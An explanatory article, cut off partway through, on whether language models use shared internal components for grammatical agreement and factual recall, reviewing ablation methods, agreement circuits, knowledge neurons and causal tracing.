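# Do language models use the same machinery for grammar and facts, and what do edits to facts damage?

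## What is being compared, and how is it measured?

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers train it by adjusting its weights, which are billions of numbers, until those probabilities fit a very large body of text. The model learns both grammar and facts from this training. A good model puts most of its probability on a plural verb such as "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", and it favours "Paris" after "France, whose capital,". Both prompts come from *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* by Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), which compares ten such tasks in five models.

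The keys prompt tests agreement, the grammatical rule that one word's form must match another's. The verb has to match "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet", so a program that only counted which words tend to be adjacent would get it wrong. The France prompt tests factual recall, since the answer isn't in the prompt and has to come from the model's weights.

A language model may or may not use the same internal machinery to choose a verb form such as "are" as it does to recall a fact such as "Paris". The question is of scientific interest, and it also matters in practice. Engineers alter a model's weights to correct a single outdated fact, and they retrain models to remove a whole body of knowledge, which is called unlearning. If grammar depends on the same parts of the model as facts, either operation could also damage the model's language.

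### Formal and functional competence

The reason to expect a split between grammar and facts comes from the human brain. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, distinguished formal competence, which is getting the form of language right, from functional competence, which is using language to reason, recall facts, follow a situation or work out what other people are thinking. Grammatical agreement is part of formal competence, while recalling a country's capital is part of functional competence. People with global aphasia have lost nearly all their language, yet they can still play chess, do arithmetic and use what they know about the world. People with semantic dementia can still speak but struggle with facts such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, even when the test uses pictures. Brain scans also show that the areas that respond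 to sentences show little activity during arithmetic. Some neuroscientists dispute this account, and Hanna and colleagues cite critics who think it relies too heavily on one kind of scan.

Mahowald and colleagues suggested that a model with human-like command of language might need separate mechanisms too. Designers could build the separation in, or it could emerge during training. A standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has no built-in grammar module, so any separation inside it must emerge during training.

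Part of their motivation was that the models of the time wrote near-perfect English but reasoned badly. That gap has mostly closed. The six models in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* by Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) averaged 85% on language tasks and 81% on physical reasoning, their weakest domain. But scores don't show how a model produces its answers, so the question about machinery still matters.

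"Functional" is a broad label, though. Han and colleagues compared language with formal, physical and social reasoning, but not with recall of facts. Even a clean split between grammar and arithmetic would not show whether a model uses the same machinery for grammar and facts in the France prompt.

### The parts of a transformer

The usual picture of a transformer comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At every word, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which has 3,072 entries in Meta's small model Llama-3.2-3B. The stream passes up through a stack of layers (28 in that model), each containing several attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes each head and each MLP as taking the stream as input, performing a computation and adding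 its output back. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of everything that earlier parts have added, and any part can influence any later one.

Attention heads move information between words. At each position a head computes how much weight to give every earlier position, then adds in a weighted mix of what it finds there. An MLP works on one position at a time. In its simpler form it computes

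$$y = W_{down}\, f(W_{up}\, x)$$

where $x$ is the stream at that word, $W_{up}$ expands it into a longer list, $f$ is a nonlinear function and $W_{down}$ shrinks the result back to size. Each intermediate value in the longer list is an MLP neuron. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final word into a raw score, or logit, for every word in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

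In the keys prompt, the model makes its prediction at "cabinet", three words after "keys". Only attention heads can move the information that the subject is plural from one word to the other. "France" likewise comes some distance before the comma where the model has to predict "Paris". Since both tasks require moving information between positions, and both can use MLP layers to transform it, it would be surprising if they shared no components.

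### Minimal pairs, BLiMP and perplexity

Researchers mostly test grammar with minimal pairs. A minimal pair is a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ in a single feature, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Pairs are necessary because a sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how rare its words are, and a well-built pair keeps both nearly constant.

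The standard collection is BLiMP, which Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) generated from templates and a vocabulary of over 3,000 words. It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and each set tests one grammatical phenomenon. Sixteen of the sets test agreement: six on subjects and verbs, eight on determiners and nouns ("that chair", not "that chairs") and two on reflexive pronouns ("many girls insulted themselves"). Guessing scores 50%, and individual human raters matched the labels 88.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) scored 81.5% overall and 89.0% on subject-verb agreement, where people scored 90.9%. Because accuracy on agreement was already so high, damage can show up as a large drop, which makes agreement convenient to study. BLiMP only tests how a model ranks sentences it didn't write, so a lower score is indirect evidence about the model's own writing.

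Facts can be measured with the same kind of comparison. Hanna and colleagues used the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" for the France prompt, and the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular verbs for the keys prompt.

A blunter measure is perplexity, which scores how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of $N$ words it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

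where $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose four words in a row get probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. The model did as well as if it had faced four equally likely words at each step. Higher is worse.

Perplexity can barely change when a model's grammar fails. For example, suppose a model has a perplexity of 10 on a 20-word passage, and at one verb it gives the correct "are" a probability of 0.6 and "is" 0.3. If damage swaps those two probabilities, the model gets agreement wrong, but perplexity rises only to about 10.35. Perplexity can also rise while grammar holds. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) damaged models in two ways that raised perplexity by the same amount, and BLiMP accuracy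 dropped sharply under only one of them. So a study that reports only perplexity doesn't show whether the damage affected grammar.

### Switching parts off

To find out what a part does, researchers switch it off and see what fails. This is ablation, and "off" can mean several things:

- Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over some collection of texts.
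- Patching runs the model on another prompt, saves the part's value there and pastes it in. For the keys prompt a natural donor is "The key on the cabinet". For the France prompt it is "Italy, whose capital,".

Zero is the riskiest replacement value, although it sounds like the cleanest. For example, a coordinate of the residual stream might sit near 40 on all ordinary text, at 41 when the subject is plural and 39 when it is singular. Setting it to 40 removes the signal about grammatical number and little else. Setting it to 0 also gives every later layer an input unlike anything in training. Agreement fails, but recall of capital cities and arithmetic might fail too, and an experimenter who tested only agreement would wrongly conclude that they had found a grammar unit.

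Some coordinates take extreme values. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values around 8,000 in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. According to *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025), last-layer coordinates that take extreme values on most inputs help models predict common words, which is useful for nearly any text. Hanna and colleagues used this to challenge AlKhamissi and colleagues' earlier claim to have located a "language network" inside models. The earlier method selected the coordinates whose activity differed most between sentences and lists of non-words, then set them to zero. Such a method is liable to select outliers, and removing those impairs the model generally.

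In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) separated two effects of replacing the output of part of a model. Deletion is the loss of whatever information the part carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put the model in a state that never occurred in training. To estimate how much of the damage is spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that hurts least. They tested GPT-2-small on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median head or MLP layer, the best constant did only 11% of the damage done by replacing the output with zero, and 33% of the damage done by replacing it with its mean. By this estimate, almost nine-tenths of the typical damage from zeroing was spoofing.

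Patching did not automatically fix the problem. When the values came from a randomly chosen prompt, 18% of the measured damage was real, compared with 89% when they came from a matched prompt, identical except for the names. These results come from one task in one small, old model, and the proportions could well differ elsewhere. The ranking is still plausible in general, and *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes a related problem with zero ablation, which required keeping more of the model to preserve its performance.

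Zero-ablation results can still be right. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions whether they set parts of the model to zero or to their mean values. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) zeroed the 1% of units that responded most to a given grammatical phenomenon. Accuracy on that phenomenon fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points when they zeroed a random 1%. The random control is weaker than it looks, because a random draw will miss most of the few outliers. They also repeated the test with mean ablation, which addresses the concern about zeroing more directly, and ablating the selected units again did more harm than ablating random ones.

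### What counts as a unit

Most of these studies speak of "neurons" or "units", and they do not all mean the same thing.

| Study | Their word | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | neuron | an intermediate value in an MLP |
| Li and Subramani | neuron | an intermediate value in an MLP |
| Kong and colleagues | neuron | an MLP value before the nonlinear function |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | unit | a coordinate of the residual stream after a layer |
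| Hanna and colleagues | neuron | a coordinate of what one head or MLP adds to the stream |

Percentages are hard to compare across these definitions. A Llama 3 model has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of 32 layers, or 458,752 in all, according to *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), so 1% is about 4,600. Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, has 4,096 stream coordinates in each of 32 layers, so 1% is about 1,300. The interventions also differ, since silencing an MLP neuron removes one contribution to the stream, while silencing a stream coordinate removes everything that earlier heads and MLPs have added there. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, object that stream coordinates don't show whether attention or the MLP produced an effect, and they measured the two separately. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also ran a finer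 search of this kind as a check.

Any test of whether two tasks use the same parts of a model has to specify how big a part is, because that choice can reverse the result. When Li and Subramani switched off whole heads and MLP layers, removing the parts important for one task hurt that task barely more than removing the parts important for another. When they switched off individual MLP neurons, removing the neurons important for a task hurt it far more than removing those important for another.

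### Three claims about sharing

The statement that grammar and facts share machinery can mean any of these:

- **Same components:** agreement and factual recall depend on the same heads, layers or neurons.
- **Same function:** those components do the same job in both tasks.
- **Shared damage:** changing or breaking one ability harms the other.

Suppose one MLP layer in a model is necessary for both a grammar prompt and a factual prompt. Fifty neurons in the layer respond to a plural subject by raising the score of "are", and fifty others respond to "France" and "capital" by raising the score of "Paris". Both tasks use the same layer, but it does a different job in each.

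Suppose the model also has an attention head that carries whatever the model has computed at the subject noun to the last word. It carries plurality from "keys" and the identity of the country from "France", so grammar and facts use the same component for the same function. An engineer then rewrites the fifty France neurons so that the model answers "Rome". The head works as before and "keys" still gets "are", so the edit doesn't damage grammar even though grammar and facts share the head's function.

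Editing a fact can also damage grammar when the two share no components. Suppose agreement and recall use separate heads and neurons, but the engineer's rewrite makes the France neurons produce an output a hundred times the normal size. That output is added to the residual stream, where it swamps the signals that the agreement heads take as input. The model then starts to choose the wrong verb forms, at least in sentences about France.

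A circuit is a small set of model components that can do a task while the rest of the model runs on corrupted input. Comparing the circuits for two tasks tests whether the tasks use the same components. Running one task's circuit on the other task is a more direct test of whether those components serve the same function in both. Finding out whether changing one ability damages the other requires making the change and testing the other ability.

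The same editing method can work on both facts and grammar even if different mechanisms underlie them. In the invented model, an engineer could rewrite the "are" neurons with the technique that worked on the France neurons, and the two sets would still do different jobs. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue otherwise in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, where they write that if the same editing methods work equally well on facts and on grammar, it stands to reason that one mechanism underlies both.

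## How does a language model make a verb agree with its subject?

*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) gives the most detailed account of agreement in a transformer, tracing it through Google's small model Gemma 2B. Each prompt contains a subject and a clause about it, such as "The executives that embarrassed the manager", and the model then has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. As in the keys prompt, the subject is plural but the noun nearest the verb is singular, so to predict "have" or "are" the model has to use the subject's number (singular or plural) rather than that of "manager".

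### One sentence through Gemma 2B

Ferrando and Costa-jussà found the relevant parts by patching in values from a prompt whose subject had the opposite number and checking which replacements changed the verb. For the executives, the route looks like this:

1. In the early layers, the information is at the subject noun. Replacing the values at that one word is enough to switch the verb.
2. By the middle layers, some of it has spread to "that" and "embarrassed".
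3. At layer 13, attention moves it to the last word. One head, L13H7 (head 7 of layer 13), has the largest effect. A head in layer 17 helps, and another head in layer 17 pushes towards the wrong verb.
4. The MLPs from layer 13 upwards turn the information into a preference for plural verbs. They contribute most of the direct effect on the verb's logits.

L13H7 spreads its attention broadly over the prompt, while the helpful head in layer 17 concentrates on the subject noun. I think that in the second step, L13H7 collects information about grammatical number partly from the words between the subject and the verb.

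What L13H7 adds to the residual stream is simple. Ferrando and Costa-jussà looked for the direction along which its outputs vary most, and that single direction separated prompts with singular subjects from prompts with plural ones. The MLP in layer 13 then responds to it, mostly through one neuron, number 2069. Gemma's MLPs are gated, which means that each neuron's value is a product of two terms:

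$$n = g(w_{gate} \cdot x)\,(w_{in} \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at the last word, $w_{gate}$ and $w_{in}$ are the neuron's two sets of input weights, and $g$ is a nonlinear function that is rarely far below zero, so the sign of the neuron's value depends mostly on $w_{in} \cdot x$. With a plural subject, L13H7's output increases $w_{in} \cdot x$, and a positive value of neuron 2069 raises the scores of "are" and "were". With a singular subject, the output decreases it, and a negative value of the same neuron raises the scores of "is", "has" and "was".

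The results for Spanish prompts were nearly the same, with the same three heads and the same MLP in layer 13, but the last MLP mattered more. It contains a neuron that is active only after plural subjects and promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English.

In their most convincing test, Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the number direction they had found in English and added it to L13H7's output on Spanish prompts with singular subjects. The model switched to plural verbs. When they subtracted the direction on prompts with plural subjects, it switched to singular verbs. In one example, the ten most likely next words included "es" and "era" (is, was) before the change and "son" and "eran" (are, were) after it, while common words such as "de" and "en" stayed on the list. A signal found in English therefore had the same effect on verbs in Spanish, which is better evidence of a shared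 function than a count of shared parts.

Two other Gemma models also had one main head for number, though in one of them the English direction fully reversed the Spanish verb only for plural subjects. Studies of other model families have similar findings. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) examined agreement in six models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, on prompts whose distracting noun always had the opposite number from the subject. It reports that a change to the last word's internal state reverses agreement and leaves other predictions mostly unchanged. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracked Pythia-1B through training and found that a sparse circuit captures most of its agreement behaviour. The head that moves most of the number information changed during training, so no particular head seems essential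 to the method.

*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) studied four "syntax heads" in GPT-2 Small that attend from a verb back to its subject. Such a head can't have selected that verb's form, since the model predicts the verb one position earlier. It could still affect what follows, for instance whether "The flower by the bed is" continues with "blooming" or "made".

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended the comparison to 29 languages and five model families. They patched every attention head and measured how much each one restored the right verb form. Languages whose verbs change with the subject relied on similar heads, and those heads attended to similar parts of the prompt. Languages without such changes were less similar. English falls between the two groups because its present-tense verbs mostly change only in the third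 person singular ("she speaks"). In those cases, its pattern moved closer to that of the conjugating languages. However, the study used artificial prompts that named a verb and asked for its conjugation, and it didn't examine MLPs.

### Earlier searches for agreement units

The search for these parts began before transformers took over. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that takes in one word at a time and carries information forward in memory cells. An LSTM can't look back at an earlier word, so it has to hold the subject's number in memory until the verb. They zeroed each of its 1,300 units in turn. Only two units consistently brought accuracy down to about chance on the harder sentences:

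- Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet" fell from 92% to 48%.
- Without unit 988, accuracy on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets" fell from 87% to 54%.

Neither loss affected simple sentences such as "the boy greets". Other units also encoded number, but only that of the most recent noun, which is enough when the subject is next to the verb. Another unit tracked whether the current word was inside a phrase separating the subject from the verb. It was strongly connected to the two number units, so the network was doing more than copying the number of the most recent noun.

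Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, brought the question to transformers, mainly GPT-2. For a prompt with a singular subject they measured the ratio

$$y = \frac{P(\text{plural verb})}{P(\text{singular verb})}$$

and then set one neuron to the value it would have had with a plural subject. (Their "neurons" are coordinates of a layer as wide as the residual stream, 768 per layer in GPT-2 Small.) The neuron's indirect effect is the relative change in $y$. If "approve" had a probability of 0.02 and "approves" 0.40, then $y$ is 0.05. If the swap raises $y$ to 0.10, the indirect effect is 1.

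When the subject stood next to the verb, the effects kept growing up to the last layer. When even one word came between them, the effects peaked in the lowest layers and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Finlayson and colleagues took this difference as a sign of two mechanisms. The Gemma circuit suggests a simpler explanation. If the subject is the last word before the verb, its number is already at the position where the model predicts the verb, so no attention head has to move it there. The distance between subject and verb mattered little. Adverbs between them strengthened the preference for the right verb form, while phrases containing another noun weakened it.

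GPT-2's attention heads proved hard to interpret, and single neurons often are too. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) therefore used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned set. These features tend to be easier to interpret than neurons. According to *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, the resulting circuits for subject-verb agreement had fewer than 250 nodes in both Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, and research from 2026 found circuits of ordinary MLP activations that are just as sparse.

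### Do different kinds of agreement use the same units?

The evidence so far concerns only verbs and their subjects. Words must also match in phrases like "these students" and sentences like "the girls insulted themselves", and a model could handle each of these rules separately. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether models do this in December 2025, using all 67 phenomena in the BLiMP benchmark and seven open models, from GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) to Mistral-7B.

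For each phenomenon they recorded the absolute value of every residual-stream coordinate at the last token of each sentence, and compared the grammatical sentences with the ungrammatical ones in a Welch t-test:

$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_{g} - \bar{a}_{u}}{\sqrt{s_{g}^2/n + s_{u}^2/n}}$$

The numerator is the difference between a unit's average size on grammatical sentences and its average size on ungrammatical ones. The denominator scales this difference by how much the unit varies within each group of $n$ sentences. The 1% of units with the highest $t$ counted as the units for that phenomenon.

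The measurement is taken at the end of the sentence, so it finds units that respond after an error has occurred. These may be different from the parts that select a verb form, such as L13H7 and neuron 2069.

The selection was at least stable. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues split the sentences in half and chose units from each half separately, the two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1% for two random sets. A second control used only grammatical sentences and labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random. The overlap was then 1.03%, as expected by chance. It would have been higher if the method simply picked units with extreme values, or units that responded to BLiMP's sentence templates.

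It is less clear whether the models need these units. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on average when Kryvosheieva and colleagues switched off either the selected units or the same number of random ones.

| Units switched off | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5%, set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
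| 1%, set to a mean value | 7.88 | 5.82 |

At 1%, the gap between targeted and random damage is large, but it varies a lot between models. Gemma-3-4B lost 20.91 points and Mistral 12.72, while DeepSeek-LLM-7B lost only 0.76. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average loss is 3.9 points. At 5%, random damage is nearly as bad as targeted damage.

I also put little weight on the mean-ablation result. Kryvosheieva and colleagues set every ablated unit to the same number, the average over all units in all layers, rather than to that unit's own average. In five of the seven models that number was almost exactly zero, so for those models the test mostly repeats the zero ablation and does little to settle the concern about zeroing.

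Sets of units for different kinds of agreement (subject-verb, determiner-noun and reflexive pronouns) shared 15% to 23% of their members on average. They shared 6% to 8% with the sets for phenomena outside agreement. In many of BLiMP's other categories, such as "quantifiers", the phenomena used largely separate units. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, which is evidence against a general-purpose grammar module, at least one made of individual units. Russian and Chinese showed a similar pattern in Gemma, although some kinds of agreement stood out much less in those languages. English agreement units overlapped by about 10% with the Russian ones and 2% with the Chinese ones.

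Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether agreement units respond only to grammar. They replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which made the meaning odd but left the grammar intact. The units that responded to these swaps overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%. This is lower than the overlap between kinds of agreement, so the researchers concluded that agreement units mainly capture syntax.

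I think the number doesn't fit that conclusion well. It is only about two percentage points below the smallest overlap between kinds of agreement, and well above the 6% to 8% for the rest of grammar. So the agreement units overlap more with units that respond to a strange word than with units for most other grammatical rules. This may be because some agreement units respond to any unexpected word, whether its form or its meaning is wrong.

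### Real grammar and invented grammar

Another way to test for specialised grammar units is to compare real rules with rules that no human language has. Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) did this in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, using six models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Real grammar is hierarchical, meaning that its rules apply to phrases, such as a subject together with everything that modifies it. The invented grammars were linear, meaning that their rules depended only on word position. One rule put "doesn't" after the fourth word, giving "a woman reads a doesn't chapter". Another reversed the whole sentence.

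Sankaranarayanan and colleagues showed the models ten labelled examples, then had them answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a new sentence followed the rule. They estimated how much each output coordinate of the attention and MLP layers contributed to the answer, and kept the top 1% for each grammar. In English, Italian and Japanese, real grammars shared far more of these coordinates with one another than with invented grammars.

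The units for real English grammar also overlapped with those for sentences like "a wug ungos the snorfle", which have English structure but meaningless content words. Switching off the English units lowered accuracy on the nonsense sentences, which is good evidence that these units don't depend on what the words mean.

Ablation supported the separation only for judgements about real grammar. Switching off the units for real grammar hurt these judgements significantly more than switching off the units for invented grammar did. For judgements about invented grammar, it made no significant difference which set was switched off. This may be because the models were often bad at the invented rules, so there was little ability to damage. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 94% on simple English sentences but 55% on reversed ones, where guessing gives 50%.

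This experiment provides less evidence about agreement than its title might suggest. Most of the ungrammatical sentences had two words in the wrong order ("a woman reads chapter a"), so the task tested word order. The model also had to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, which may involve different machinery from writing a grammatical one.

### The nearest comparison with facts

Only one of these studies compared agreement with anything close to factual knowledge. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, applied Finlayson and colleagues' method to XGLM and mBERT. Besides agreement, they tested common word pairs, such as "police officer", and typical properties, such as apples being red. They then compared the 30 neurons with the largest effect on each task. The top neurons for different agreement constructions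 overlapped substantially, but almost none of them were among the top neurons for word pairs or typical properties.

That fits a separation between grammar and knowledge, but 30 neurons is a very small sample. XGLM has 25,600 by their count, and the effect on simple English agreement kept growing until they had changed 16.5% of them, or about 4,200. When a clause separated the subject from the verb, nearly every additional batch of neurons increased the effect. Two abilities could share thousands of neurons with modest effects even if the 30 neurons with the largest effects on each didn't overlap.

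The agreement studies identify a head, L13H7, that moves the subject's number to the verb position, and neurons that turn it into a verb form. None of the studies tested the same models on prompts like "France, whose capital,", so they don't show whether L13H7 also helps to move the identity of a country.

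## How does a language model recall a fact?

To complete "Beats Music is owned by", a model has to predict "Apple" at the word "by". As with agreement, attention brings information forward from an earlier noun, but here the model also has to get the answer from its weights.

Researchers split such a fact into a subject (Beats Music), a relation (is owned by) and an attribute (Apple). The subject is what the fact is about, which isn't always the grammatical subject. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the subject is Merkel.

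### One prompt, step by step

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced recall through GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts that each model answered correctly. With a last step from later research, the route for Beats Music looks like this:

1. In the early and middle layers, MLPs at "Music", the last token of the name, add information about the company. The model hasn't reached the relation yet, so it loads many attributes at once.
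2. Attention brings information about the relation to the last position.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at the last position attend to "Music" and extract "Apple".
4. Late MLPs at the last position raise the scores of plausible answers.

To test the first step, Geva and colleagues converted the residual stream at the end of each name directly into word scores, as if it had come from the last layer. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Zeroing the early MLPs' contributions at that position reduced this share by about 88%, while zeroing attention's contributions reduced it by less than 30%. Zeroing ten layers at a time, as they did, is a crude intervention, but they treated the MLPs and attention the same way.

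They then blocked attention from the last position to selected words. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and did so at earlier layers, so information about the relation seems to reach the last position before information about the subject.

For 68% of prompts, the answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention layer, compared with 31% for MLP layers. When attention heads extracted the answer, it ranked only about 1,000th on average among the words encoded at the subject, so the heads weren't just copying a finished answer. In 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL, a head's own weights linked the name to the answer. Attention therefore does more than transport facts stored in MLPs.

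These heads do a similar job to L13H7, the agreement head in Gemma 2B, but L13H7 mainly signals singular or plural, while a recall head selects one attribute out of many.

### Several weak signals that add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined the last two steps, mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They found that several kinds of component contribute to the answer independently. For "Germany has capital city", they would work like this:

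- Subject heads attend to "Germany" and promote its attributes, such as "Berlin", "German" and "Rhine".
- Relation heads attend to "has capital city" and promote capitals in general, such as "Berlin", "London" and "Rome".
- Mixed heads attend to both and do both jobs.
- Late MLPs also promote capitals in general, without favouring the right one.

Suppose the subject heads add 3 to the logits of "Berlin", "German" and "Rhine", and the relation heads add 3 to those of "Berlin", "London" and "Rome". "Berlin" ends up with 6 and the others with 3. Because probabilities grow exponentially with logits, "Berlin" becomes about 20 times as likely as any of the others ($e^3 \approx 20$), although neither group alone could single it out. Subject heads can also promote irrelevant words. For example, one subject head still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

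*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar division in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released commercially in 2024. The researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs made of more interpretable features. They then drew an attribution graph, which maps how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one path led from "Dallas" to Texas, and another led from "capital" to a group of features that make the model more likely to name a capital. Both paths contributed to the output "Austin".

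The researchers checked the graph by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing the features that promote capitals made it name something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". These are examples where the method worked, but it gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head attends to one word rather than another.

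Some components work against the right answer, as one head did in Gemma's agreement circuit. For similar prompts, *ADAG* (2026) describes groups of neurons, including one that promotes "Springfield" when the question mentions Chicago and another that suppresses the names of state capitals.

A component that promotes every capital after "has capital city" works much like a grammatical one, because it helps determine what kind of word comes next. Some measures of recall don't detect such components. For example, a head that raises "Paris" and "Rome" equally doesn't change Hanna and colleagues' score for the France prompt. A circuit found with such a measure may therefore leave out the part of recall most likely to overlap with grammar.

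### MLP layers as key-value memories

The idea that MLPs store facts owes much to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), who proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that each MLP neuron works like an entry in a lookup table. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at one word. The key $k_i$ is neuron $i$'s row of input weights in $W_{up}$, and the value $v_i$ is its column of output weights in $W_{down}$. The better $x$ matches the key, the more of the value the neuron adds to the stream.

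For each of 160 keys sampled from a 16-layer model, graduate students read the 25 training passages that activated it most. They found a recurring pattern for every key. The patterns were mostly superficial in the lower layers, such as text ending in "substitutes", and more often about meaning in the upper layers, such as text about television shows.

The values were harder to interpret. Even in the upper layers, a value's top word matched the word following the passage that most activated its key at most 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. Single entries also rarely determined a layer's output. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every individual value.

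The name "memory" is slightly misleading, since a key that matches text ending in "substitutes" holds no fact about the world. The key-value account describes how any MLP neuron works, including Gemma's agreement neuron, number 2069, so it gives no reason to expect separate neurons for facts and grammar.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts. They used BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, with prompts like "The capital of Ireland is __". A knowledge neuron, in their sense, is an MLP neuron that contributes substantially to the right answer across many wordings of the same fact. They scored each neuron with integrated gradients:

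$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

$P(\cdot)$ is the probability of the right answer when the neuron has a given value, $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal value, and $\alpha$ scales the neuron from zero up to that value. Since only one neuron changes, the integral simplifies to $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.40 normally and 0.25 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.15. The score is therefore the drop in probability caused by zero ablation of that one neuron, though Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

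For each prompt, they kept neurons that scored more than a fifth of the maximum. They then kept only the neurons that appeared for most wordings of the fact, to remove those that respond to syntax or to particular words. But a neuron that promotes capitals in general would pass this filter, because every wording of the Ireland prompt asks for a capital.

Consistent with that concern, two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, out of about four per fact, while facts with different relations shared 0.09. Dai and colleagues adjusted the filter until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five, so the figure of four reflects that choice and isn't a finding about BERT.

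Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them increased it by 31%. Zeroing a similar number of neurons chosen for high activity reduced the probability by only 1.5%. The knowledge neurons therefore matter, but most of the answer's probability remained without them. They were also mostly in the top layers, and Dai and colleagues measured them at the blank, so they may help promote the answer at the end rather than look up the fact at the subject. More recent research still uses this kind of score, although *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that learned features are a better unit of analysis than neurons.

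### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a different way to locate recall. Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", the vectors that represent those tokens at the input. The model usually gets the answer wrong.
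3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved state, at one word and one layer.

The indirect effect of that state is how much of the answer's probability it brings back:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

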